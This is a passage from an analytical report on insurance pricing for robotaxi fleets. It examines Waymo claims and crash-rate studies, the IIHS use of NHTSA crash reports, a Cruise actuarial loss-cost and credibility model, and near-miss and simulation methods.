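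Claimants may also behave differently when the other party is a technology company. In *Get way more money on your Waymo cases* (Cowan, 2026), the lawyer Ryan Cowan tells other lawyers that a case against Waymo differs from an ordinary car case in where to file, what to sue for and what evidence to demand. If many lawyers take this advice, Waymo may face more or larger claims than a private driver would for the same crash.

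If Waymo's low claim count came mainly from how it handles claims, the cars driven by its own staff should have had a similarly low count. Over 14.4 million miles, those cars had 2.22 property damage claims per million miles, 34% below the benchmark, and careful, trained drivers probably account for some of that difference. In the 2024 study, the system driving alone had about 0.36 claims per million miles, 84% fewer than the staff. The comparison is rough because the two sets of miles come from different years and cities, but the gap is so large that claims handling probably doesn't explain most of it.

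The same check is weaker for injuries. The staff had eight injury claims in 14.4 million miles, and the system had two in 25.3 million. The rates differ greatly, but a few more or fewer claims would change the difference considerably.

### Waymo's part in the research

Waymo supplied the claims and mileage for its own cars, and it benefits commercially from a good safety record. Its employees made up three of the 2023 study's six authors and four of the 2024 study's six. Swiss Re is more independent, but it too could gain from a growing market for insuring driverless cars. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation without both companies' data.

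The best defense of the studies is their method. Di Lillo and colleagues published each step, chose the less favorable mileage estimate, and relied on a process that insurers had designed for paying claims, not for research. A revised version of the first study appeared in the journal *Heliyon* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024). Waymo said it had also submitted the second to a journal, and that the paper described both injury claims, which at least lets readers judge those crashes for themselves. Di Lillo and colleagues also propose that others use the method for different regions and driving systems. An insurer could do so with its own claims data if a fleet operator shared its mileage.

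### Ten times as many miles, but no new claims study

The 2024 study appears to be the latest of its kind. Jang, who reviewed the field in June 2026, cites no claims comparison covering more than 25.3 million miles. Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, so the published claims cover less than a tenth of the system's driving.

Updating the comparison could make the estimate far more precise. If the 2024 claim rates had held, Waymo would have had about 21 injury claims over 271.3 million miles, compared with about 279 for human drivers. The 95% interval for the reduction would shrink from 72%–99% to about 88%–95%. However, the larger dataset would combine more software versions and cities.

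NAMIC, an association of American mutual insurers, wants credible data on claim frequency, severity, causation and repair costs before insurers set different rates for automated and human-driven miles (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Swiss Re and Waymo have published good evidence on frequency and some on causation. Waymo and its insurers must already know much of what its claims have cost, but they have not published a comparable study of severity.

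## Crash reports as pricing data: the 2026 IIHS study of Waymo

Few insurers can see Waymo's claims, but its crash reports are public. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. IIHS, which car insurers fund, used those reports to estimate how often Waymo's driverless cars crash. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) looked at crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police and found 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

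NHTSA collects the reports to find safety defects, not to measure crash rates. Turning them into a crash rate took several steps, and an insurer needs to know how much each step affects that rate.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes involving these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the automated car hit something, or if no other vehicle was involved. Late or false reports can cost a company up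 to $27,874 per violation per day.

The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drove. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, and 10 involving its competitor Zoox. They could not calculate a crash rate for either company because neither publishes enough mileage data.

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and the order's penalties for false crash reports do not cover those figures. No national rule requires operators to report mileage, although California requires them to report it to state regulators, as Virginia's transportation department pointed out to NHTSA in 2026.

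An insurer can refuse to cover a fleet that won't disclose its miles. The lack of public mileage data is a bigger problem when the fleet is new, because the insurer then needs a wider average to combine with the fleet's short record. The only public average for driverless cars is Waymo's.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written description of the crash. The first two are among the most useful rating factors for a driving system, and an insurer would have to get them from the company if they were withheld.

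### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

The IIHS study used 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They described 977 separate incidents, because companies filed updates and sometimes two companies reported the same crash. Teoh and colleagues kept 736 of these incidents. They removed the rest because they happened off public roads, because a human was driving, or because they were not really crashes, such as when the arm of a parking gate hit the car.

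Most of these were trivial, because companies at the time had to report almost any contact. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They always counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but generally did not count one if somebody complained of pain and left the scene. They accepted a decision when at least two of the three researchers agreed, and discussed the remaining cases.

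The researchers judged 159 crashes to be police-reportable or possibly so. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Waymo's cars drove 50.0 million miles without a human driver during the study, so their rate was 64 ÷ 50.0 = 1.28 such crashes per million miles.

The researchers based the human benchmark on police-reported crashes and government mileage estimates from the same four urban areas. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Human drivers had about 900,000 crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Both rates count vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two human-driven cars counts twice. Counting it once would make the human rate look far too low next to Waymo's, which includes every Waymo in a crash.

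The 95% interval for Waymo's reduction is 60% to 75%, but it accounts only for chance. The researchers' judgment matters more, because they were confident about only 25 of Waymo's 64 crashes and classed the other 39 as "maybe".

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
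| Definitely or maybe police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All reported crashes left after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

The last row compares all Waymo crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes that reached the police, so the comparison is unfair. The first row may be closer to the truth than the second. The federal reports mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes that the researchers called reportable, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest. Including all the "maybe" crashes was a cautious choice that probably made Waymo look worse.

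The descriptions also show who hit whom, which matters for liability cover. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers thought the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

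### Two crashes in Austin

An insurer that prices by territory needs a rate for each city. The results varied widely.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
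| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Swiss Re weighted its benchmark by Waymo's miles in each city, but the IIHS total reflects where humans drive. Weighting the four human rates by Waymo's miles lowers the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84, but lowers the reduction only from 68% to 67%.

Austin shows how a small sample can mislead an insurer. An insurer that priced by the rates in the table would charge more than three times as much per mile in Austin as in Phoenix, but Austin's rate is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. One crash fewer or one more would have changed the rate to 1.8 or 5.4 per million miles. The exact Poisson method gives a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, which includes the rates of all the other cities.

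Two crashes would not have been surprising even if Waymo drove just as well in Austin as elsewhere. At the other three cities' combined rate of 1.25 per million, it would have expected 0.70 crashes in Austin. The chance of two or more is then about 15%. An actuary would therefore give Austin's own record very little weight. (Jang's credibility model deals with city differences more formally.)

Later data support this caution. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21.1 million rider-only miles in Austin, 38 times as many as in the IIHS study. Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles there, compared with 0.56 in Phoenix. The Austin rate is 84% below Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in that city. An insurer that had tripled its Austin price because of those two crashes would probably have lost the business to a competitor.

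### Crashes that the police never hear about

According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of human drivers' crashes and a third of those with injuries are never reported to police. A robotaxi company has sensors that record the impact and faces fines if it fails to report a crash.

To account for differences in reporting, the IIHS researchers removed the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported. Waymo instead adds an estimate of unreported human crashes. It assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Its adjusted benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which implies about 2.56 before the adjustment. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 82% below the adjusted benchmark and 74% below the unadjusted one. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ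 between places, so the national 32% may be wrong for a particular city.

Another solution is to count only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. Waymo makes no adjustment for under-reporting of these crashes, and its rate of them is still 82% below the benchmark, at 0.29 per million miles against 1.61. This is strong evidence that the reduction does not depend on how researchers handle under-reporting.

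Waymo's results have also been steady. In June, Waymo (2026) announced that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, and 82% fewer with any injury, over more than 220 million miles through March 2026. In the next update, which covered 271.3 million miles through June, the reductions were 95% and 82%.

The figure for serious injuries is much less certain than the one for all injuries. Waymo says it had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. At a 95% reduction, that means about three crashes where 58 were expected. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo confirms a serious injury from the police report and lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains one. This uncertainty matters to insurers because serious injuries lead to the most expensive claims.

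### Finding the right human drivers to compare

IIHS and Waymo reach similar results overall but differ widely on San Francisco. IIHS estimates that Waymo's injury crash rate there is 76% below the human rate, while Waymo estimates 90%. They differ mainly because IIHS estimates the human benchmark at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo estimates it at 6.71.

The adjustment for under-reporting explains only part of this gap, since Waymo's benchmark would still be about 4.6 without it. Most of the rest probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the city itself. Waymo uses data for the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

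Waymo's benchmark is a better match for its driving, but IIHS's is easier for an outsider to check. An insurer's greatest risk is mixing the two. If it applied the 90% reduction from Waymo's comparison to IIHS's human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, it would expect a rate of 0.13, less than half the 0.31 that IIHS counted for Waymo in San Francisco. A percentage discount is only valid for the human rate it came from. It's safer to start from the system's own crashes per mile, which don't depend on a benchmark.

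The government's mileage estimates can also distort a benchmark. In Phoenix, the estimate for human drivers fell from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024, while the number of crashes barely changed, so the human crash rate appeared to rise by 22%. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports, and found that the anomaly did not affect their main conclusions. But an insurer that set its Phoenix price as a percentage of that benchmark would have raised the price by 22% without good reason.

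Neither comparison fully accounts for differences in time of day or type of street. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Almost half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of humans', although the human data often lack the speed limit. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, which would make Waymo's record look worse, while slow streets should make its crashes less severe. Working out the combined effect requires knowing how many miles humans drive at each hour on each kind of street.

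The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. About 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Part of Waymo's low injury rate therefore comes from having fewer people in the car to injure. This can't be the main explanation, because airbag crashes fell just as much and a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not it has passengers. But if a fleet's cars spend less time empty, its injury claims per mile could rise even though the cars drive no worse, so an insurer should ask for occupied and empty miles separately.

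### One system, several crash rates

Waymo's "crash rate" can be anything from a hundredth of a crash per million miles to more than seven, depending on what one counts.

| Event | Number | Rider-only miles | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash in the federal reports, after IIHS's exclusions | 372 | 50.0 million, to December 2024 | 7.4 |
| Police-reportable crash | 64 | 50.0 million, to December 2024 | 1.28 |
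| Crash with any reported injury | About 182 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 0.67 |
| Liability claim (property damage or injury) | 11 | 25.3 million, in the 2024 Swiss Re study | 0.43 |
| Police-reportable crash with Waymo as a possible main contributor | 10 | 50.0 million, to December 2024 | 0.20 |
| Crash with a serious or fatal injury | About 3 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 0.01 |

Of these rates, insurers should use the liability claim rate to price liability cover, since Waymo was probably not to blame for most of the crashes in the first three rows. Nearly half of its injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and the IIHS study suggests that the Waymo was usually the vehicle in front.

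An insurer without claims data might estimate claims from crashes, using the ratio for human drivers. Human drivers have about 4.06 police-reported crashes and 3.1 property damage liability claims per million miles, or 0.76 claims per crash. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles gives 0.98 claims. Waymo actually had 0.36, just over a third as many. The calculation is rough, because the two human rates come from different years and only one excludes freeways. But the overestimate is large, and the obvious reason is that Waymo's cars seldom cause the crashes they are in. A driving system with a different mix of crashes would need a different ratio.

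Crash reports are more useful than claims for detecting differences and changes in risk, because there are more of them and they arrive sooner. With 64 crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 49 to 82. With 11 claims, it runs from about 5 to 20, so the highest plausible claim rate is almost four times the lowest. An insurer could set its overall price from claims and use police-reportable crashes to adjust it between cities or over time. This works only if the share of crashes that become claims stays about the same.

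Waymo's police-reportable crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but chance could explain the fall because there were only 16 crashes in 2023. Total reports per mile are a less reliable measure of the trend, because the 2025 rules no longer require a report when another vehicle hits an automated car and causes only minor damage. The automated car was stationary in 58% of the crashes IIHS reviewed, so reports per mile have probably fallen since June 2025 for reasons unrelated to driving. The rule change does not affect counts of injury and airbag crashes, which companies have had to report throughout.

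The age of the data also matters, because Waymo has driven more than 80% of its rider-only miles since the IIHS study period ended. Both IIHS and Waymo combine all software versions. Waymo defends this by noting that safety researchers often group several manufacturers' systems together, and that splitting the miles by version would make each estimate less certain. Combining versions is reasonable for judging whether robotaxis have made roads safer, but less so for pricing insurance for next year's software.

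### What insurers still want to know

Crash reports supply only part of the data that NAMIC wants before insurers rate automated miles differently. Washington reported this demand shortly before the IIHS study came out.

- **Frequency:** The reports give a good crash frequency for Waymo and none for its competitors. Claim frequency has to come from claims.
- **Severity:** The reports give the worst injury in each crash but not how many people it injured or what their injuries cost.
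- **Causation:** The written descriptions often make clear who hit whom, but companies can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of them.
- **Repair costs:** The reports describe damage in vague terms such as "minor damage". A minor impact can destroy expensive sensors, so this says little about the bill.

Repair costs particularly concern NAMIC's members. In a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, NAMIC (2026) complained that these costs continue to rise much faster than inflation.

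NAMIC is right that these data are necessary for an accurate price per mile. But charging the same price for both kinds of miles until the data are complete is also a pricing decision, and the evidence on frequency already suggests it is wrong for Waymo. An insurer could start with a small discount and increase it as claims data accumulate. Insurers also have some of the missing data. When a robotaxi damages a customer's car, the insurer may pay for the repair and then recover the money from the robotaxi company, so it has a record of the cost. If insurers pooled those records, they could begin to estimate severity without waiting for Waymo to publish the data.

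### Fixing the federal reports

Teoh and colleagues call their own method unsustainable, because the number of crash descriptions to read will keep growing with the fleets. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The study recommends that NHTSA:

- require every company to report its miles by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately
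- mark one complete, current record for each crash
- record who or what was driving just before impact, and distinguish remote driving from remote advice
- use the same injury scale and crash types as its other databases
- replace vague descriptions of damage with standard codes, and stop companies from withholding an entire description.

The first change would help insurers most. With monthly miles by location, they could calculate each fleet's crash rate in each city and compare the rates before and after a major software update.

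NHTSA had already improved the data in some ways in 2025. The $1,000 threshold removes many trivial crashes, and two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information. NHTSA also dropped the zip code from the form in June 2025, which made the data worse for pricing by territory, but restored it that September.

IIHS was among those who commented on the order in spring 2026. NHTSA replied that May, in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), that it would keep the order in its current form. It said that many of the proposed changes would add to companies' workload or require a costly overhaul, and described the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for defects, not a program for comparing crash rates.

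NHTSA's current order runs only until April 2028, but the agency also plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which could give insurers and researchers another chance to ask for mileage data. Waymo supports the call for better reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), and the industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository. As of late July 2026, the legislation was stalled in Congress.

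## A loss cost per mile for a robotaxi fleet: the Cruise actuaries' model

A robotaxi company knows much more about its collisions than it has to report to NHTSA, and it can use that knowledge to estimate its claims before it has had many. In 2023, Otuteye and four colleagues on Cruise's risk and actuarial staff published a method for doing this. They calculate the expected liability cost per mile, which a company needs to negotiate with insurers and to decide how much risk to keep. They start from the fleet's planned miles and estimate how many collisions there will be, how many of those will lead to claims, and what the claims will cost.

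### From miles to injury claims

The number of injury claims comes from one formula:

injury claims = (miles ÷ miles per collision) × share of collisions with some liability × share of collisions with an injury

Otuteye and colleagues apply it to a fictitious company that plans to drive 125 million robotaxi miles in New York in 2023.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | One per 100,000 miles | 1,250 |
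| Collisions with some liability | 60% of collisions | 750 |
| Injury claims | 20% of those | 150 |
| Cost of injury claims | About $171,000 each | $25.7 million |
| Cost per mile | $25.7 million ÷ 125 million miles | $0.21 |

The example gives the fleet no responsibility for 40% of its collisions, half the responsibility for another 40%, and full responsibility for the remaining 20%. The fleet's average liability share is therefore 40% (0.4 × 50% + 0.2 × 100%), but it faces a claim in 60% of collisions. An actuary who used the 40% to count claims would undercount them by a third.

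The method assumes that courts will judge driving software much as they judge a human driver, by asking whether it drove with reasonable care. In most states, a fleet that was half responsible for a collision would pay half of the other party's losses. In a few, people who were partly negligent recover nothing, so the same collision could cost the fleet nothing. Lawsuits alleging that the car is defective follow different rules and could be much more expensive. Otuteye and colleagues treat them as a possible source of rare, very large losses.

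The $0.21 covers only injury liability, before expenses and profit. It leaves out damage to other people's property and the 500 collisions for which the fleet is not responsible, although some of those would cost the fleet money too. If the driver at fault has little or no insurance, the fleet's uninsured motorist cover may have to pay for its passengers' injuries.

### What an injury claim costs

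A new fleet has had too few claims for anyone to know its average cost. Otuteye and colleagues suggest starting with the average for ordinary commercial vehicles and multiplying it by a factor for each important difference.

| Difference | Likely effect on the average claim |
|---|---|
| Speed | Changes with the square of the average speed |
| Policy limit | Higher if the policy pays up to a higher limit |
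| Vehicle design | Depends on weight, shape and safety features |
| Operating conditions | Higher with more night driving, lower on safer routes |
| Occupants | Higher with shared rides, lower with empty cars |
| Driving behavior | Lower, because the system is never drunk or distracted |

If a fleet averages 20 mph and ordinary commercial vehicles average 25 mph, the speed factor is (20 ÷ 25)², or 0.64. If a higher policy limit then raises the expected claim by 25% and empty cars lower it by 10%, the combined factor is 0.64 × 1.25 × 0.9 = 0.72. An average claim of $100,000 becomes $72,000 before an allowance for inflation.

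Multiplying the factors works only if each one measures something different. A fleet that keeps to quiet streets will also drive slowly, so it could get credit for the same advantage under both speed and operating conditions. Average speed is also a rough guide to injuries, because a car that averages 20 mph in city traffic can still hit someone at 40 mph.

The worked example omits these factors and assumes a cost per injured person of $175,000 when the fleet is fully responsible, $150,000 when it is half responsible, and $125,000 when a human is fully responsible. The system's average is higher partly because, as with driver assistance, it should have few minor collisions. The people it injures also include pedestrians and cyclists, who have no car to protect them.

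Each injury claim involves 1.58 injured people on average. One in three of the fleet's claims comes from a collision for which it is fully responsible, and two in three from a collision for which it is half responsible, so the average claim is

1.58 × (⅓ × $175,000 + ⅔ × 50% × $150,000) ≈ $171,000

### How far the total could stray

Otuteye and colleagues simulated the year 100,000 times to see how much the total might vary. In each run, the computer randomly drew the number of collisions, then the fleet's responsibility, the number of injured people and the cost of their injuries. The average total was $25.7 million, with a standard deviation of about $3.5 million, or 14% of the average. If the totals roughly follow a bell curve, 95% of years would cost between $18.8 million and $32.6 million, or 15 to 26 cents a mile.

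This range reflects only chance variation between runs. It doesn't account for error in the assumed collision rate, which was the same in every run. If the rate were one collision per 50,000 miles instead of one per 100,000, the expected cost would double to $0.41 a mile, far outside the range.

The example also allows for almost no very large claims. It draws injury costs from an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a cost above x is e^(−x ÷ mean). With a mean of $175,000, about one injury in 300 costs more than $1 million, and an injury costing $10 million practically never happens. The full method is more realistic because it sorts injuries into six levels, from minor to fatal, each with its own average cost. Otuteye and colleagues acknowledge that this would produce more extreme losses. The need for the full method became clear later in 2023, when a Cruise car hit a pedestrian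 and dragged her 20 feet, and the company halted operations nationwide, according to Claims Journal's *Driverless Cars Covered 5x More Test Miles in California in 2023* (2024).

The simulation treats losses as independent, which its designers concede is doubtful when one system drives every car. If uncertainty about the software gives the whole fleet's collision rate a standard deviation of 30%, the standard deviation of the year's losses rises from $3.5 million to about $8.5 million.

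### How many claims make a reliable record

The fictitious company also has a record of 200 injury claims from January 2021 to June 2022, which cost $0.15 a mile after adjustments for inflation and late claims. An actuary has to decide how to weight this figure against the projected $0.21.

The oldest method, classical credibility, begins by asking how many claims a record needs before an actuary can rely on it alone. The usual standard in car liability insurance is 1,084 claims. At that size, the number of claims has a 90% chance of falling within 5% of the number expected. If claims follow a Poisson distribution with an average of n, their standard deviation is √n, which is 1/√n as a share of the average. In a bell curve, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so the standard requires

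1.645 ÷ √n = 0.05

This gives an n of about 1,082, almost exactly the traditional figure.

That standard considers only the number of claims, but a pure premium also depends on their size. Mayerson, Jones and Bowers, in *On the Credibility of the Pure Premium* (1968), multiplied it by

1 + (variance of claim size ÷ square of average claim size)

In their data the ratio in brackets was 3.23, which raised the standard to 4,577 claims. Allowing for occasional very large claims raised it further to 4,713. They calculated that a record of only 1,084 claims would have a 90% chance of being within 10.6% of the expected cost, rather than 5%.

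The 4,713 figure that Otuteye and colleagues use in their example has a weak basis. It comes from 2,116 property damage claims that one large company received in 1952, with an average cost of $89.82. Mayerson and colleagues warned readers not to rely much on the number until someone had repeated the calculation with more and newer claims. Price changes since 1952 don't affect the figure, because the formula uses only relative variation, but it does depend on the type of claim, since injury costs vary differently from the cost of dented fenders. Applying the same 90% and 5% test to the robotaxi example's own simulated losses gives a standard of about 3,000 claims, although a realistic number of very large injury claims would raise it again.

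When a record falls short of the standard, actuaries usually give it a weight equal to the square root of the fraction it has reached:

√(200 ÷ 4,713) = 20.6%

The square root limits random error. A record of n claims has a random error proportional to 1/√n. Multiplying the record by √(n ÷ 4,713) makes its contribution to the error proportional to 1/√4,713, the same as that of a record that meets the full standard.

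This rule is very hard on safe systems, because they take so long to accumulate claims. The 21 or so injury claims projected for Waymo's 271.3 million miles would give its record a weight of only 7%. If the other 93% went to the human benchmark, Waymo would get a discount of about 6% on injury cover for having 92% fewer injury claims. The rule is designed to keep prices stable and takes no account of whether the alternative estimate is any good. (Bühlmann–Straub credibility, which Jang uses, does better by comparing the differences between risks with the random variation within each one.)

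### Letting old claims fade

Cruise went through fourteen major software releases between its first driverless ride and its millionth driverless mile, about fifteen months later. At that pace, the 18 months of claims in the example would span around seventeen releases.

Otuteye and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of past claims as they age. They multiply the usual credibility by e^(−bt), where t is the time in years from the middle of the claims record to the middle of the period they are pricing, and b sets how quickly old claims lose their value. In the example, t is 1.75 years and b is 0.2, so the factor is 0.70:

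20.6% × 0.70 = 14.5%

14.5% × $0.15 + 85.5% × $0.21 ≈ $0.20 a mile

Under the method, b should be higher when software is improving faster, but its value is a matter of judgment because there is no formula for calculating it from data. The choice hardly affects the small fleet in the example, because that fleet's record has little weight even before b reduces it. It matters much more for a fleet with enough claims to meet the full standard, as the table shows for the same two estimates of $0.15 and $0.21.

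| Decay rate (b) | Time for old claims to lose half their weight | Blended cost with 200 claims | Blended cost with 4,713 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no decay) | Never | 19.4¢ | 15.0¢ |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 19.6¢ | 15.9¢ |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 19.8¢ | 16.6¢ |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 20.1¢ | 18.2¢ |

In the table, faster improvement also leads to a higher price, even though the decay factor is there because the software is getting safer. This happens because decay shifts weight from the past record to the projection, and in this example the projection gives the higher loss cost. The contradiction is harmless here because the figures are invented, but an actuary could easily repeat it with real ones. The factor reflects how out of date the claims are, not whether next year's will be higher or lower. If there is good evidence of steady improvement, it makes more sense to lower the old claim rate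 directly, as actuaries do when human drivers' claims follow a trend.

Otuteye and colleagues justify the lower weight by pointing to rapid improvement, and they require the actuary to have evidence of it. But an update can also make driving worse, and the method would react slowly to that. If the company's past claims had cost 30 cents a mile instead of 15, the blended estimate would rise only from 19.8 to 21.9 cents. They also suggest measuring age from the average date of the miles driven instead of the middle of the period, which would help when a fleet is growing quickly because it gives recent experience more weight.

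### Checking the company's own assumptions

Past claims count for only 14.5%, so most of the price depends on what the fictitious company believes about its own cars. The collision rate is a "safety performance target", which is meant to include improvements the company expects to make. The liability shares come from the company's near misses and simulations. Its actuaries and engineers agree on these numbers among themselves, and a company that wants cheap insurance has a reason to be optimistic.

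Cruise's real record shows how much the assumptions matter. Cruise (2023) reported 36 collisions in its first million driverless miles, nearly all of them in San Francisco, and one injury. Cruise was the main contributor to two of the 36 collisions, according to IoT World Today's *GM's Cruise Reveals Its Driverless Safety Record*.

| | Fictitious fleet | Cruise's first million miles |
|---|---|---|
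| Collisions per million miles | 10 | 36 |
| Share with some liability (for Cruise, share in which it was the main contributor) | 60% | 6% |
| Share with an injury | 20% | 3% |
| Implied injury claims per million miles | 1.2 | 0.06 |

Cruise had more than three times as many collisions per mile as the fictitious fleet, but the same formula gives it about a twentieth as many injury claims. At $171,000 per claim, Cruise's injury claims would cost about one cent a mile instead of 21. Two collisions and one injury are too few to set a price from, and a company can owe money for a collision without being the main contributor to it. But the comparison shows that an actuary can't take the collision rate from one source and the liability and injury shares from another. Cruise's sensors could detect the tap of a hand, and a count that includes such light contact will have a low share of injuries.

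A comparison with human drivers also shows that the example is useful for learning the method but is not a realistic estimate of what a robotaxi costs to insure. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* describes a study of ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco that found one crash every 15,414 miles, or 64.9 per million. The fictitious fleet has 85% fewer collisions per mile than those drivers. Yet it has 1.2 injury claims per million miles, slightly more than the roughly 1.0 in Swiss Re's human benchmark, and 6 property damage claims per million miles, about twice as many as in that benchmark.

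Liability can be disputed even with the best records. In Cruise's one injury collision, its car was turning left when another car went straight from a turn-only lane at more than 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. Police held the other driver responsible, but Cruise still recalled its software to make the system drive more defensively. An actuary could reasonably put Cruise's liability at either 0% or 50%, and with so few injuries, that choice would change the estimate a great deal.

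An insurer can protect itself by checking each assumption separately. The fictitious fleet should have about 312 collisions every three months, and chance alone would rarely move that number by more than 11%. If there were 400, the insurer would know within one quarter that the assumed collision rate was too low. Checking injury claims would take much longer, because only about 38 would come from those three months, and many would arrive late.

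### Near misses in place of claims

In a near miss, or "traffic conflict", two road users come close enough that they might collide if neither changed speed or direction. Near misses are far more common than crashes, and a robotaxi's sensors record them in detail. Otuteye and colleagues suggest using them to estimate who would have been responsible if the cars had collided. Insurance researchers have also studied near misses among human drivers. *Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events* (2025) describes several such studies, including one in which Guillen and colleagues predict how often near misses happen and use that frequency as a measure of a driver's risk.

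Near misses can also provide an estimate of the collision rate. Researchers measure the time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other at their current speeds and directions, and record the lowest value in each encounter. A crash is an encounter in which it reaches zero. Using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events, they fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to zero. If the curve covers encounters closer than u seconds, the chance that one of them ends in a crash is

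(1 − h × u ÷ s)^(1/h)

Here s describes how spread out the close encounters are, and h how quickly they thin out toward zero. (This form applies when h is positive and h × u is less than s.)

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study by Anis and colleagues that used automated vehicles' sensor data to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. An insurer with such estimates could look for a change in risk soon after a software update, without waiting for claims.

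The method's weakness is that it depends on extending a curve beyond the data. With u = 1.5 seconds, s = 0.4 and h = 0.20, about one close encounter in 1,000 ends in a crash. With h = 0.25, it is one in 65,000. An insurer can't set a usable price if the data are too limited to show which value is right. A driving system with very fast reactions could also pass close to other cars quite often and almost never hit one. The relationship between near misses and claims therefore has to come from the system's own record, and it may change with the next version.

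### Simulated traffic in place of claims

Simulation needs no real miles. Kim, Kleiber and Weber (2022), in *Microscopic Traffic Models, Accidents, and Insurance Losses*, propose pricing a car's insurance by how its software drives instead of by who owns it. They tested the idea in the open-source traffic simulator SUMO, using a model of Wildau, a German town of about 10,000 people.

The simulated cars don't crash on their own, so Kim and colleagues added accidents to the traffic. Police recorded about 48 injury accidents in the area in 2020. Nationally, 11.8% of police-recorded accidents involve an injury, which suggests about 407 accidents in total (48 ÷ 0.118). The researchers spread these over the year, picked a random car from the fleet for each accident, and set the expected loss equal to the square of the car's speed. They then changed how the fleet drove. The table shows the expected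 annual loss, in arbitrary units, when the fleet makes up half of the passenger traffic and accelerates gently.

| Fleet's top speed | Gap to the car ahead | Loss if driving style doesn't affect accident risk | Loss if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (11 mph) | 3 seconds | 2,173 | 199 |
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 2 seconds | 5,712 | 1,578 |
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 1 second | 10,021 | 6,946 |

In the third column, the most aggressive fleet costs 4.6 times as much as the most cautious one, because its accidents happen at higher speeds. In the last column, it costs 35 times as much. Nearly all of the extra difference comes from the assumption that each additional second of following distance divides the accident risk by e, or about 2.7. Two additional seconds reduce the risk by a factor of 7.4, and 4.6 × 7.4 is 34. The researchers chose this formula rather than deriving it from accident data. The model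 is good for working out the consequences of an assumption about safe distances, but an insurer would still need real crash data to test the assumption. Kim and colleagues leave calibrating and testing such models to future research.

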